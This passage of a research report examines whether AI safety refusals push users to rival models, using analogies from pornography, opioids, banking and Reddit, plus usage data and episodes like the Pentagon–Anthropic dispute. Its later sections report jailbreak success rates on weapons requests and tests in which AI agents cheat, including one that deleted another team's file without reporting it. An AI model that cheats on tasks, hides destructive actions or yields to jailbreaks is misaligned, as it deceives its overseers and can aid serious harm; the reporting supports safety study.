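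The opioid case looks worse than the AI one partly because many OxyContin users were physically dependent and could not simply stop, whereas most people can do without a chatbot's answer. Heroin was also cheap and potent, while a user who leaves a frontier model may have to accept a weaker one. The closest AI parallel to a dependent user is a determined attacker who will use whatever is available and whose alternative has no safeguards. The case is less relevant to a restriction that a developer imposes from the start, because Purdue changed the pill after 14 years on the market, when many people already depended on it. Alpert and colleagues suggest that similar measures might work better in countries where opioid problems are only beginning.

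### British banks and foreign branches

A capital requirement sets how much of its lending a bank must fund with its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses but costs more than borrowed money. Between 1998 and 2007, Britain's Financial Services Authority set a separate requirement for each bank it regulated, including the British subsidiaries of foreign banks. The requirements ranged from 8% to 23% of assets weighted by risk. Foreign banks could also lend in Britain through branches, which are legally part of the parent company and followed their home countries' rules, usually a flat 8%. British companies could borrow from the banks the Authority regulated or from these branches.

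Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used changes in these requirements to estimate how much lending the branches took over. They needed changes that were not themselves a response to lending. The regulator based its decisions mainly on how a bank was organised and how it reported, not on frequent reviews of its finances, and losses on a bank's loans did not predict when its requirement would change. When a requirement rose by a tenth, say from 10% to 11%, the bank's lending fell by about 7%.

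Aiyar and colleagues then built a reference group for each branch, made up of regulated banks that lent to the same industries. They found that when capital requirements reduced the reference group's lending by 1%, the branch's lending rose by 3%.

The leakage rate was about a third, not the 300% suggested by comparing a 3% gain with a 1% loss, because the branches were much smaller than the regulated banks. The 104 regulated banks in the sample lent an average of £9.5 billion each, so 1% of their combined lending was about £9.9 billion. The 173 branches lent an average of £630 million each, so 3% of their combined lending was about £3.3 billion.

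The total was probably higher, because borrowers could also turn to banks abroad or sell bonds, which the estimate doesn't count. Aiyar and colleagues expect these routes to matter less, since a lender without a local office knows less about local borrowers. They also warn that the figure may not apply to other times or places. Foreign branches were growing in Britain throughout the period, and a larger group of unregulated lenders could absorb more of the lending.

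Other regulated banks did not significantly increase their lending when one of them faced a higher requirement. Aiyar and colleagues think this is because the branches could undercut them, since regulated banks faced an average requirement of 11%. If a similar pattern held in AI, users turned away by one careful developer would mostly go to careless ones, and the harm ratio would be higher than an average of all rivals suggests. But banks compete on price, while a user refused by one model may be happy with any model that answers, even if its developer is strict about other things.

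The harm ratio for bank lending depends on the purpose of the rule. If the rule is meant to slow a credit boom, a pound lent by a branch does about as much damage as a pound lent by anyone else, so the ratio is about 1 and the rule keeps two-thirds of its effect. If it is meant to protect banks from failing, a loan backed by less capital is riskier, although the losses from a branch's failure may fall partly on its home country.

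Some of the leakage happened inside banking groups. Preliminary results in the same study suggest that groups with both a regulated subsidiary and an unregulated branch moved loans from the subsidiary to the branch, and did so more readily than unrelated banks replaced each other's lending. In a second paper, *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) conclude that regulators in different countries would have to cooperate to stop the leakage. International banking rules now include an arrangement of this kind, in which a foreign bank's home regulator matches certain increases in the host country's capital requirement.

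### Communities that Reddit shut down

Reddit hosts thousands of discussion forums. In November 2017 it banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Researchers have documented the forum's links to misogyny and violence. In February 2020 Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting. That forum was for supporters of Donald Trump and had a history of harassment and conspiracy theories. Organisers of both communities set up their own websites and urged members to follow.

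Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, collected every available post from the 120 days before and the 120 days after each move. The table shows their totals, with comments counted as posts.

| Community | Users before | Users after | Posts before | Posts after | Posts per user, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 37 and 69 |
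| r/Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 | 20 and 181 |

The Incels' new site had only 13% as many people posting as the old forum, but they wrote 15% more posts. When r/The_Donald moved, the number of users fell by about half, but the number of posts fell by only 10%. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report that daily posts fell significantly after both moves. They tested for a break in the trend at the time of each move, so they could find a fall even if posting later recovered enough to raise the total, as it seems to have done among the Incels.

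The leakage rate therefore depends heavily on whether it is measured in users or posts. For r/The_Donald, it was 48% of users or 90% of posts, giving break-even harm ratios of 2.1 and 1.1. Both leakage figures leave out anyone who went somewhere other than the community's own site. Posts seem the better unit if the harm is abuse that other people read, and users if the harm is that members become extremists.

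The average in the last column rose because casual members did not follow their communities to the new sites, not because the new sites made people more active. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by looking for identical usernames before and after each move, and found 8,651 for r/The_Donald and 286 for r/Incels. These people had already been unusually active on Reddit, and they posted less after moving. This supports the suspicion that leakage by count understates leakage among the most committed users.

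The content also changed in one of the communities. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured this with software that scores the toxicity of text and with counts of particular words. Former members of r/The_Donald became more toxic and more hostile towards their usual targets, such as Democrats. They also used "we" and "they" in ways that suggest a sharper division between insiders and outsiders. Among the Incels, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

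Average toxicity, like average posting, can rise simply because the worst members are the ones who move. Suppose 80 mild members of a forum each do one unit of harm and 20 fierce members each do six, for a total of 200. If only the fierce members move, average harm per member triples from two units to six, even though nobody behaves worse than before. Total harm falls to 120. The break-even condition accounts for this, because a leakage rate of 20% multiplied by a harm ratio of 3 is 0.6. But someone who looked only at the new site would see a group three times as harmful per member as the old one and might blame the ban.

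The study follows the communities for only four months, so it can't show whether they kept shrinking or grew back. Reddit's front page and search results no longer led people to them, and fewer newcomers arrived at both new sites, which points towards long-term decline. But Horta Ribeiro and colleagues worry that a smaller, angrier group with no outside moderators might organise harassment more effectively, which its own posts might not reveal.

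A company further up the supply chain can sometimes also restrict the services that users move to. In 2022, Google's app store began to require stricter removal of violent threats and misinformation. McRae (2025), in *Vertical Governance of Online Speech*, presents evidence that this pressure changed what people posted on three social media platforms with lax rules. Cloud companies and app stores could put similar pressure on AI services that depend on them, but not on a model that someone runs at home.

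### Which case is most like AI?

The results differ too much to average.

| Case | Leakage rate | Harm ratio | Period studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | From about 50% to all of the lost visits | Not measured, probably highest at fringe sites | 6 months |
| OxyContin | Not measured | Well above 1 unless nearly everyone switched | 3 years, later extended to 7 |
| UK bank capital | About a third, probably more | About 1 for the total amount of credit | 9 years of quarterly data |
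| Reddit communities | 13% and 48% of users, 115% and 90% of posts | Unclear for r/Incels, probably above 1 for r/The_Donald | 4 months |

Pornhub has the most in common with a consumer chatbot. Its rivals are free and easy to find, and the company restricted part of what it offered while keeping the rest. The main difference is that the purge removed four-fifths of Pornhub's library, whereas most people seldom ask an AI model for anything it refuses. A much smaller share of an AI developer's users would have a reason to leave, although the leakage rate among those users could be just as high.

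Bank lending is closer to business use of AI because switching suppliers takes work in both. A new lender has to learn about a company before lending to it, and a company that has built software around one model has to test and adapt another before it can switch. That work may be why leakage was lower for banks than for Pornhub. But a capital requirement only makes loans scarcer, while an AI developer's refusal leaves the customer with nothing, so the bank figure could understate leakage in AI, even among business customers.

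Unlike users in the other cases, members of the Reddit communities moved as a group. The organisers built the new sites, advertised them and, for r/The_Donald, let members reserve their old usernames. Because a few people had done this work, switching took each member very little effort. Setting up an open-weight model is also much easier for someone who can follow another user's instructions, so the technical difficulty of the task may be a poor guide to how many people in an organised group will manage it.

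Displacement grew over time in the two cases where researchers could track it. Pornhub's rivals took months to gain visitors, and the illegal opioid market became more dangerous for years. A developer that sees little change at its rivals a few weeks after it refuses a use should therefore not assume that the rest of that use has stopped.

The long-run effect also depends on whether the restriction reduces the number of new users. The Reddit bans seem to have done so, but the new OxyContin pill apparently did not. One possible reason is that Reddit removed the place where newcomers used to find the communities, while doctors kept prescribing OxyContin and patients could still become addicted by swallowing it. Someone who would discover a dangerous use of AI only by chance, while talking to a popular chatbot, is like Reddit's newcomers. A refusal may stop that person even if it hardly slows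 anyone who was already looking.

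## What AI usage data show about switching between models

To measure the leakage rate of an AI developer's restriction, a researcher would need to know how many requests of the restricted kind the developer served before and after the change. They would also need the same two numbers for every supplier that users might turn to after a refusal, and a comparison group of similar users whom the restriction did not affect. No published study appears to have all these data for any developer.

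Each company holds only part of the data on switching. A developer can see which requests it refuses and whether users then reword them, but not where users go if they leave. A rival that receives the request next doesn't know that another developer refused it. If the user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company has a record. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) write in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the ideal experiment would give randomly chosen users access to a model and withhold it from others. A developer could do something similar by applying a new refusal to half of its accounts for a month. But to learn where the refused users went, it would have to survey them or buy browsing records.

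Economists have mostly relied on OpenRouter instead, because it sells access to hundreds of competing models through one interface and publishes how much text each model handles. Their studies show what customers do when a new model comes out or when prices differ. Neither is a safety restriction, so the evidence about leakage is indirect.

### When a new model arrives

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected daily figures for 249 models between January and April 2025 and plotted the use of leading models around three releases. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped as customers took up the new model, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama 3.1 did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained users quickly, but none of their likely competitors lost noticeable traffic.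 Fradkin concludes that Anthropic's new model mainly replaced its old one, whereas Google's models seem to have expanded the market.

Demirer and colleagues, whose paper replaces that early study, saw the same pattern at Anthropic when Claude 4 Sonnet came out. They also looked at Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model that xAI released in August 2025 and that was free in a popular coding app. Within a week it had a very large share of OpenRouter's traffic, but use of the other leading models stayed on trend.

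If most early users of Claude 3.7 switched from Claude 3.5, the older model was probably the next-best choice for many of them. Restricting only a developer's newest model might therefore send users back to the previous one. A rule that covers all of a developer's models removes that option, and the release data don't show where those users would go instead.

The method also misses moderate switching because the market was growing so fast. OpenRouter's daily traffic rose from about 50 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) to more than 250 billion during the three months Fradkin studied. A rival could lose customers to a new model, gain others from the general growth and show no dip in usage. Over longer periods, the leaders change often. None of the ten most-used models of December 2025 existed in February of that year, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some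 point during the year.

Growth would also hide displacement caused by a safety restriction. In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University, Lisk (2026) found that weekly traffic tripled between August 2025 and February 2026, growing more than 4% a week. If a refusal sent rivals extra traffic equal to 0.5% of the total, ordinary growth would add as much within a day.

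Fradkin also found that popular apps use several models. In the coding apps Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second. SillyTavern, an app for chatting with fictional characters, relied most on DeepSeek and Claude but also used many smaller models. These are totals for each app, so each user may stick to one model. Still, the apps already work with several suppliers, which removes much of the effort of switching. OpenRouter also lets app makers name fallback models that take over under set conditions. An app could conceivably use this feature to send refused requests to another model automatically, though neither study records whether any app does.

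### Why customers stay

Demirer and colleagues used company-level records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for July 2023 to June 2025. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. But most of the firms that used several models still sent more than 90% of their traffic to one of them, which the economists interpret as experimentation. The figures probably overstate firms' reliance on a single model. Azure did not offer Anthropic's models at the time, so a firm that used GPT-4o on Azure and bought Claude elsewhere would appear to use only one model. The figures may also overstate switching between developers, because most of the popular models on Azure came from OpenAI, and a firm using two of them would count as using several models.

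Customers do not seem to choose models mainly on price. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models cost 87% to 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores. In the 2026 journal version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis also estimate a difference of about 90%. Yet open models' share of OpenRouter traffic was about 25% in January 2025, rose to 45% in August, and was about 25% again in December.

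Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tried to put a value on this reluctance. In their OpenRouter data, closed models handled 80% of the tokens on average, at about six times the price of open ones. They looked for cases in summer 2025 where an open model was cheaper than a closed model and scored higher on benchmarks. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both counts, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. When they simulated moving all such customers to the better open model, average prices fell by about 70% and benchmark performance rose by 14%. Some of the customers could have saved money just by moving to a newer closed model.

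Nagle and Yue list possible reasons for staying but do not test them. A company may have spent months adjusting its software to one model's habits, or may want an established supplier that it can hold liable. Some buyers may distrust Chinese models, and others may not have noticed that cheaper models exist. The effect of a safety restriction would depend on the reason. It might even help keep customers who pay extra for a model they consider safer or more reliable, but a refusal could prompt customers who have never looked at the alternatives to do so.

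The best-known price estimate comes from Demirer and colleagues, who found a price elasticity of about −1.1, meaning that a 1% price rise was associated with a 1.1% fall in use. They compared companies that host the same open model at different prices, so the estimate measures switching between hosts and is little guide to how readily customers would replace one model with another. The response is also rather weak for identical products, and part of it comes from OpenRouter's software, which steers many requests towards cheaper hosts.

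Lisk's thesis looks at switching between different products. Prices of individual models hardly ever change, so Lisk combined 53 models into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models, and sorted these into open and closed groups. When a product's price rose by 10%, use of another product in the same group rose by about 1.3% on average, while use of a product in the other group rose by less than 0.1%. Switching was about 15 times as strong within groups as between them.

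That ratio depends on Lisk's assumption that the relevant market, including customers who don't appear in OpenRouter's data, was twice as large as the observed traffic. If it was 2.5 times as large, the ratio rises to 52, and at three times, Lisk's model stops giving meaningful results. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the whole market, although many of the other customers would never consider using it. The thesis is reasonable evidence that customers treat open and closed models as different kinds of product, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

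### Loyal customers and refused requests

Together, these studies suggest that ordinary business customers who occasionally meet a refusal will probably stay. Those who leave will more often switch to another closed model than to an open one. The usage data therefore offer little support for a developer's fear of losing a large part of its business over safety refusals, at least for refusals that most customers rarely meet.

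But a customer can keep using its main model and send only the refused requests elsewhere. Suppose a firm sends 10,000 requests a month to its main model, which refuses ten of them, and an employee gives all ten to a second model. The leakage rate is 100%, even though the main model still handles 99.9% of the firm's requests. A firm that sends 95% of its traffic to one supplier may have opened an account with another to handle refused requests. The Azure records count tokens, so we can't tell from them whether a firm is using the second account for this purpose or for casual experimentation.

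People who want help with something forbidden are even less like the average customer. If every closed model refuses to help with an attack, an attacker has only open models left, even though customers usually prefer to switch to another closed model. An attacker is also unlikely to care about a supplier's legal liability or the months of work a company has put into its customer-service software.

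Such people are too few to affect the totals, and they have reasons to hide. OpenRouter sorts a sample of requests into subjects such as programming, health and roleplay, but a request to find a flaw in someone else's server could look like ordinary programming. Its data on individual apps cover only those that agree to publish their usage in return for a 1% discount. The data also leave out anyone who runs a model at home.

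Their leakage rate is probably higher than that of ordinary customers, but how much higher may depend on the task. In December 2025, at least 90% of OpenRouter's traffic went to models that scored about 0.6 or less on a standard index of benchmarks, when the best model scored above 0.7. Most customers evidently manage without the most capable model. People whose forbidden task needs only a middling model, such as writing a convincing scam email, have more models to switch to than people who need the best model to find new software flaws.

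### How easily safeguards against misuse break

The effect of displacement also depends on the harm ratio, and researchers do have some comparative data on that. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. In two of these tests, Gray Swan requests help with chemical or biological weapons using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The table gives the chance that one attempt succeeds against each of three of the newest models, and the chance that at least one of 50 attempts would succeed if the attempts were independent.

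| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

A single attempt at getting chemical weapons help is four times as likely to work on Gemini 4 Neon as on GPT-6.2 Astra. After 50 attempts the difference is less than twofold, so the choice of model matters less to an attacker who keeps trying. But this comparison assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones are not, and a developer may close the account long before the fiftieth. Success also depends on the attacker's skill. In a competition that Gray Swan ran in November, only 1,179 of the 4,508 people who tried to break a range of models for prizes succeeded even once. The success rate per attempt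 ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest.

The break-even condition compares the rival with the restricted developer as it was before the restriction, when it still answered the request. Gray Swan's figures describe models whose safeguards are already in place, so the ratio of 5.7% to 1.4%, about 4, is not the harm ratio in that condition.

Suppose a developer used to answer 1,000 dangerous requests a month and then adds safeguards that let only 1.4% through. The 986 refused users each try once on a rival that lets 5.7% through, and 56 succeed. The total number of requests answered falls from 1,000 to 70. If the two models' answers are equally useful, the harm ratio is about 0.06, and the restriction has prevented most of the harm despite full leakage.

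If the 986 users all switch to an open-weight model without working safeguards, they all get answers. The harm ratio is then the usefulness of that model's answers divided by the usefulness of the restricted model's answers. It exceeds 1 only if the open model is more capable at the task or the restricted developer had been limiting harm in some other way, such as by monitoring for suspicious accounts. Refusing a plainly dangerous request may therefore fail to reduce harm, but the refused users' switching is less likely to raise harm above its level before the refusal.

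Jailbreak tests don't measure how useful the answers are, so a model that resists most jailbreaks may still give very dangerous help when one succeeds. They also don't account for who is asking, and the people who switch to a rival may be more dangerous than those who give up.

The results also depend on whether the developer's classifiers were on or the tester faced only the model's own refusals. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions of OpenAI's model before its release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with all their safeguards on refused these requests throughout the testing. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a test of the model as published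 may make it look safer than it will be once an attacker has removed them.

Other comparisons give mixed results. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held under the same conditions in which those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. But in covert tests that spring, the US Government Accountability Office got feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours each, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The office asked about homemade bombs and attacks on the power grid. It labelled the results Platform A to D, so readers can't tell which developer did worst, but the tests show that a user refused by one of these companies may be able to get help from the same company by persisting.

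A model's safeguards can also change after release. SecureBio regularly gives models from ten developers a set of 542 biology prompts and records how many of the hazardous prompts each model refuses and how many of the harmless ones it answers. Most scores in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) were steady through October, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A biologist with a legitimate question would have had good reason to try another developer's model in October, but somewhat less reason a few weeks later.

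### When ordinary work moves too

That biologist might also move all their other work to the rival, in which case the rival's general behaviour matters as well as its safeguards against misuse. Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, cheat at ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

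InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Moonshot and Z.ai, the maker of GLM, were among those that cheated most, although two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated even more. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so two models from one developer can differ as much as models from different developers.

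These numbers are closer to a true harm ratio than the jailbreak scores, because a refusal to help with biology doesn't change how often the same model cheats at bookkeeping. A customer who left Claude Fable 5.2 for Gemini 3.8 Flash would move to a model that cheated 15 times as often in this test. The harm from their ordinary work could rise, even if the refusal that made them leave had prevented nothing dangerous. But the number of runs with cheating is a poor measure of the damage, because cheating on a safety check could be much worse than the nuisance of deleting a colleague's file, and a customer who reviews the agent's work may catch either.

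The ranking may also differ in other kinds of work. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and all five broke the rules at least sometimes. Models from the same two companies took the top seven places in Gray Swan's test. The institute used another AI model to search the records for cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the search may have missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

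## Episodes in which an AI developer refused or withdrew a service

News reports and company statements sometimes show where a customer went after a developer turned it away, but usage totals can't. The clearest recent case involved a single customer, the US military.

### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. On Friday 27 February the department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that the work was worth up to $200 million.

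The contract therefore moved within a day. The two refused uses may not have moved with it, because OpenAI says it refuses them too. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

The contract language that OpenAI published is looser than that list. It lets the department use the models for "all lawful purposes". It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so this clause by itself adds little to the existing rules. OpenAI relies more on practical limits. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the classifiers that screen their use, and its security-cleared engineers work alongside the government's staff. OpenAI argues that a fully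 autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the deal doesn't provide.

The surveillance clause at first ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. That left some doubt about whether it covered personal data that anyone can buy, such as location records from phone apps. On 2 March OpenAI published an addition that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. Axios reports that critics still thought the deal left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

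OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. If so, the harm ratio is below 1 and the refusal did no damage by sending the work elsewhere. If the critics are right, the ratio could be well above 1. Outsiders can't settle this because the work is classified. In either case, the department dropped Anthropic altogether, so it also moved all the work that Anthropic had been willing to do. A business that meets an occasional refusal can instead send just that request to another supplier.

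OpenAI might have taken on classified work even without the refusal. It says that it had held back earlier because its safeguards weren't ready, and that it had been working on them since. The refusal may have affected when OpenAI made the deal more than whether it made one.

Consumers, by contrast, moved towards the developer that had refused. Claude reached first place in US app downloads on Saturday 28 February (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026), and some people on social media called for users to drop ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates by the app-analytics company Sensor Tower that Americans removed ChatGPT from their phones that Saturday at nearly four times the previous day's rate. Sensor Tower also estimated that Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and by another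 51% on the Saturday.

These percentages make the movement look larger than it was, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. On Monday 2 March, Claude's worldwide users rose by 10% and ChatGPT's by 3%. If the same ratio holds for daily users, ChatGPT gained about 18 times as many that day as Claude. In the United States, ChatGPT's daily users fell by 13% on the Saturday but were only 2% below the previous week's level. Claude had also been climbing Apple's US App Store rankings for weeks, from 124th on 28 January to roughly a hundred places higher by 22 February, five days before the department cut it off.

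The pattern is similar among business customers. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time in April in an index compiled by Ramp, an expense-management company. The index found that 34.4% of businesses paid for Anthropic's products and 32.3% for OpenAI's. But Anthropic had quadrupled its share over the previous year (VentureBeat, 2026), so it would probably have taken the lead at about that time even without the dispute. Anthropic lost a government contract because of the refusal, but apparently few customers elsewhere.

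### OpenAI's block on China

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, but until mid-2024 many Chinese companies built products on its models through its API, which lets other software send requests to a model. On 24 June 2024 these companies began to receive emails warning that OpenAI would start blocking their requests on 9 July. OpenAI told Reuters only that it was taking further steps against use from unsupported regions, so the block was not clearly a safety restriction.

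Chinese rivals responded within a day, two weeks before the block began. Reuters' *Chinese AI firms court OpenAI users as it plans API restrictions* (2024) describes offers from three of the largest. Baidu promised free migration and enough tokens for its own model to match a customer's OpenAI usage. Alibaba offered free tokens and migration help, and Zhipu announced a "Special Migration Program". The technology reporter Dong puts Alibaba's offer at 22 million tokens and Zhipu's at 150 million. Dou's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* (2024) reports that nearly ten developers besides Alibaba made similar offers.

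None of these reports includes the number of customers who accepted. The offers are weak evidence even of what the block caused, because Dong also describes a price war already under way involving more than a hundred Chinese models. Companies would probably have offered some of the discounts under another name without the block.

The block also differs from an ordinary refusal because the affected companies were already using a service that OpenAI did not officially support in their country. Much of the use it stopped was therefore circumvention. People who lose a workaround can switch to a rival, find another workaround or give up, and it is unclear which they will do. The study of American pornography laws left the same uncertainty about VPN users. OpenAI's customers had stronger reasons to switch than to give up, since many had a product to keep running and rivals were offering to move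 them for free.

Chinese models have improved greatly since then. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark, according to Shen's *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (2026). Chinese open-weight developers' share of tracked traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace rose from almost nothing to over half in the year to April 2026, according to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026).

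Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the Chinese company 360 Security Technology, predicted in 2024 that OpenAI's exit would speed up the local industry's growth, and the industry did grow. But OpenAI's exit is only one of many possible causes. Another is the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. Within two months of that release, Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13%, according to figures from the research organisation RAND.

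### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Fable had been on the market for three days. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to screen users by nationality. On 26 June the government allowed the company to restore Mythos to selected government organisations, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

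The order was not a safety restriction in this report's sense, because the developer opposed it. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But the order is the closest thing to an experiment in withdrawing a frontier model, because customers lost access overnight with little warning.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that the directive was issued because someone had found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. This is the substitution argument again, made here by a company about a restriction on its own model. If Anthropic was right, attackers could still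 find those flaws after Fable was withdrawn. The argument doesn't cover attackers who wanted help that only Fable could give.

The best-known substitute was GLM-5.2. Zhipu launched it one day after Anthropic cut off access (Shen 2026, *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*), and Zhipu's founder called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" while advertising the new model's openness. The timing was partly luck, since Zhipu would have released GLM-5.2 whatever happened to Fable. It had opened a test version to some subscribers about two days earlier, according to a Chinese report from the morning after the launch (新智元 2026, *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放*).

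*Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post about the suspension, used OpenRouter's records to examine which developers gained. The first three columns of figures below are the post's weekly shares of OpenRouter traffic. The last column uses the post's volumes for Anthropic, 5.95 trillion and 5.63 trillion tokens. For the other developers, it multiplies their shares by the post's rounded weekly totals of 29 trillion and 32 trillion tokens.

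| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change in weekly traffic from 9–15 June to 23–29 June (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −0.3 |
| Zhipu | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +2.1 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.7 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | 0.0 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −0.2 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 |
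| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −0.9 |

The figures in *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) don't support its conclusion that Zhipu took most of the share Anthropic lost and that Anthropic was the only major company to miss out on the market's growth. Zhipu gained about seven times as much traffic as Anthropic lost. MiniMax lost about three times as much as Anthropic, though nobody had restricted its models, and Google and Tencent also lost traffic. Customers were clearly moving for some reason other than the suspension, most likely the launch of a cheap and capable new model.

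Even the size of Anthropic's loss depends on the starting point. The week of 9–15 June is a poor baseline because it includes both the excitement over Fable's release and the first days of the suspension. If Anthropic had kept its share from that week, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, a trillion more than it did. Measured against its share in the week before Fable's release, the shortfall is half a trillion. But Anthropic handled about a fifth more tokens at the end of June than before the release.

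The daily figures also suggest that the launch of GLM-5.2 caused the increase. Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.1, was available on OpenRouter throughout, and in the three days after Anthropic switched Fable off, its traffic was below its usual 63 billion tokens a day. GLM-5.1's traffic then jumped to 231 billion on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 arrived on OpenRouter, and to 345 billion the next day, before customers settled on the newer model. This isn't conclusive, because two of the three days after the shutdown fell on a weekend and GLM-5.1 was a poor replacement for Fable. Still, if displaced Fable users had caused the increase, it would more likely have started on 13 June than on 16 June.

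Many of those users may have gone back to Anthropic's older models. Claude's release history on OpenRouter suggested that customers treat the previous version as the next-best choice, and that version remained available during the suspension.

OpenRouter handles a small and unusual part of the market, and data on American businesses look better for Anthropic. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share barely changed. Only 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI used platforms offering open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Of those, 93.2% also paid Anthropic. These businesses were heavy users of AI, with median spending per employee about 23 times that of the typical business buying AI, so they seem to have been adding models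 to the ones they already used.

Ramp's index counts a company as a customer however much it spends, so the index would miss a company that moved most of its work elsewhere but kept its account. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth did slow in June, largely because of the government's order, and then rebounded. Revenue reached an annual rate of $65 billion in July, up from $47 billion in May. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (Slash, 2026) reports that Anthropic retook the lead from OpenAI that month in card transactions analysed by Slash, a payments company.

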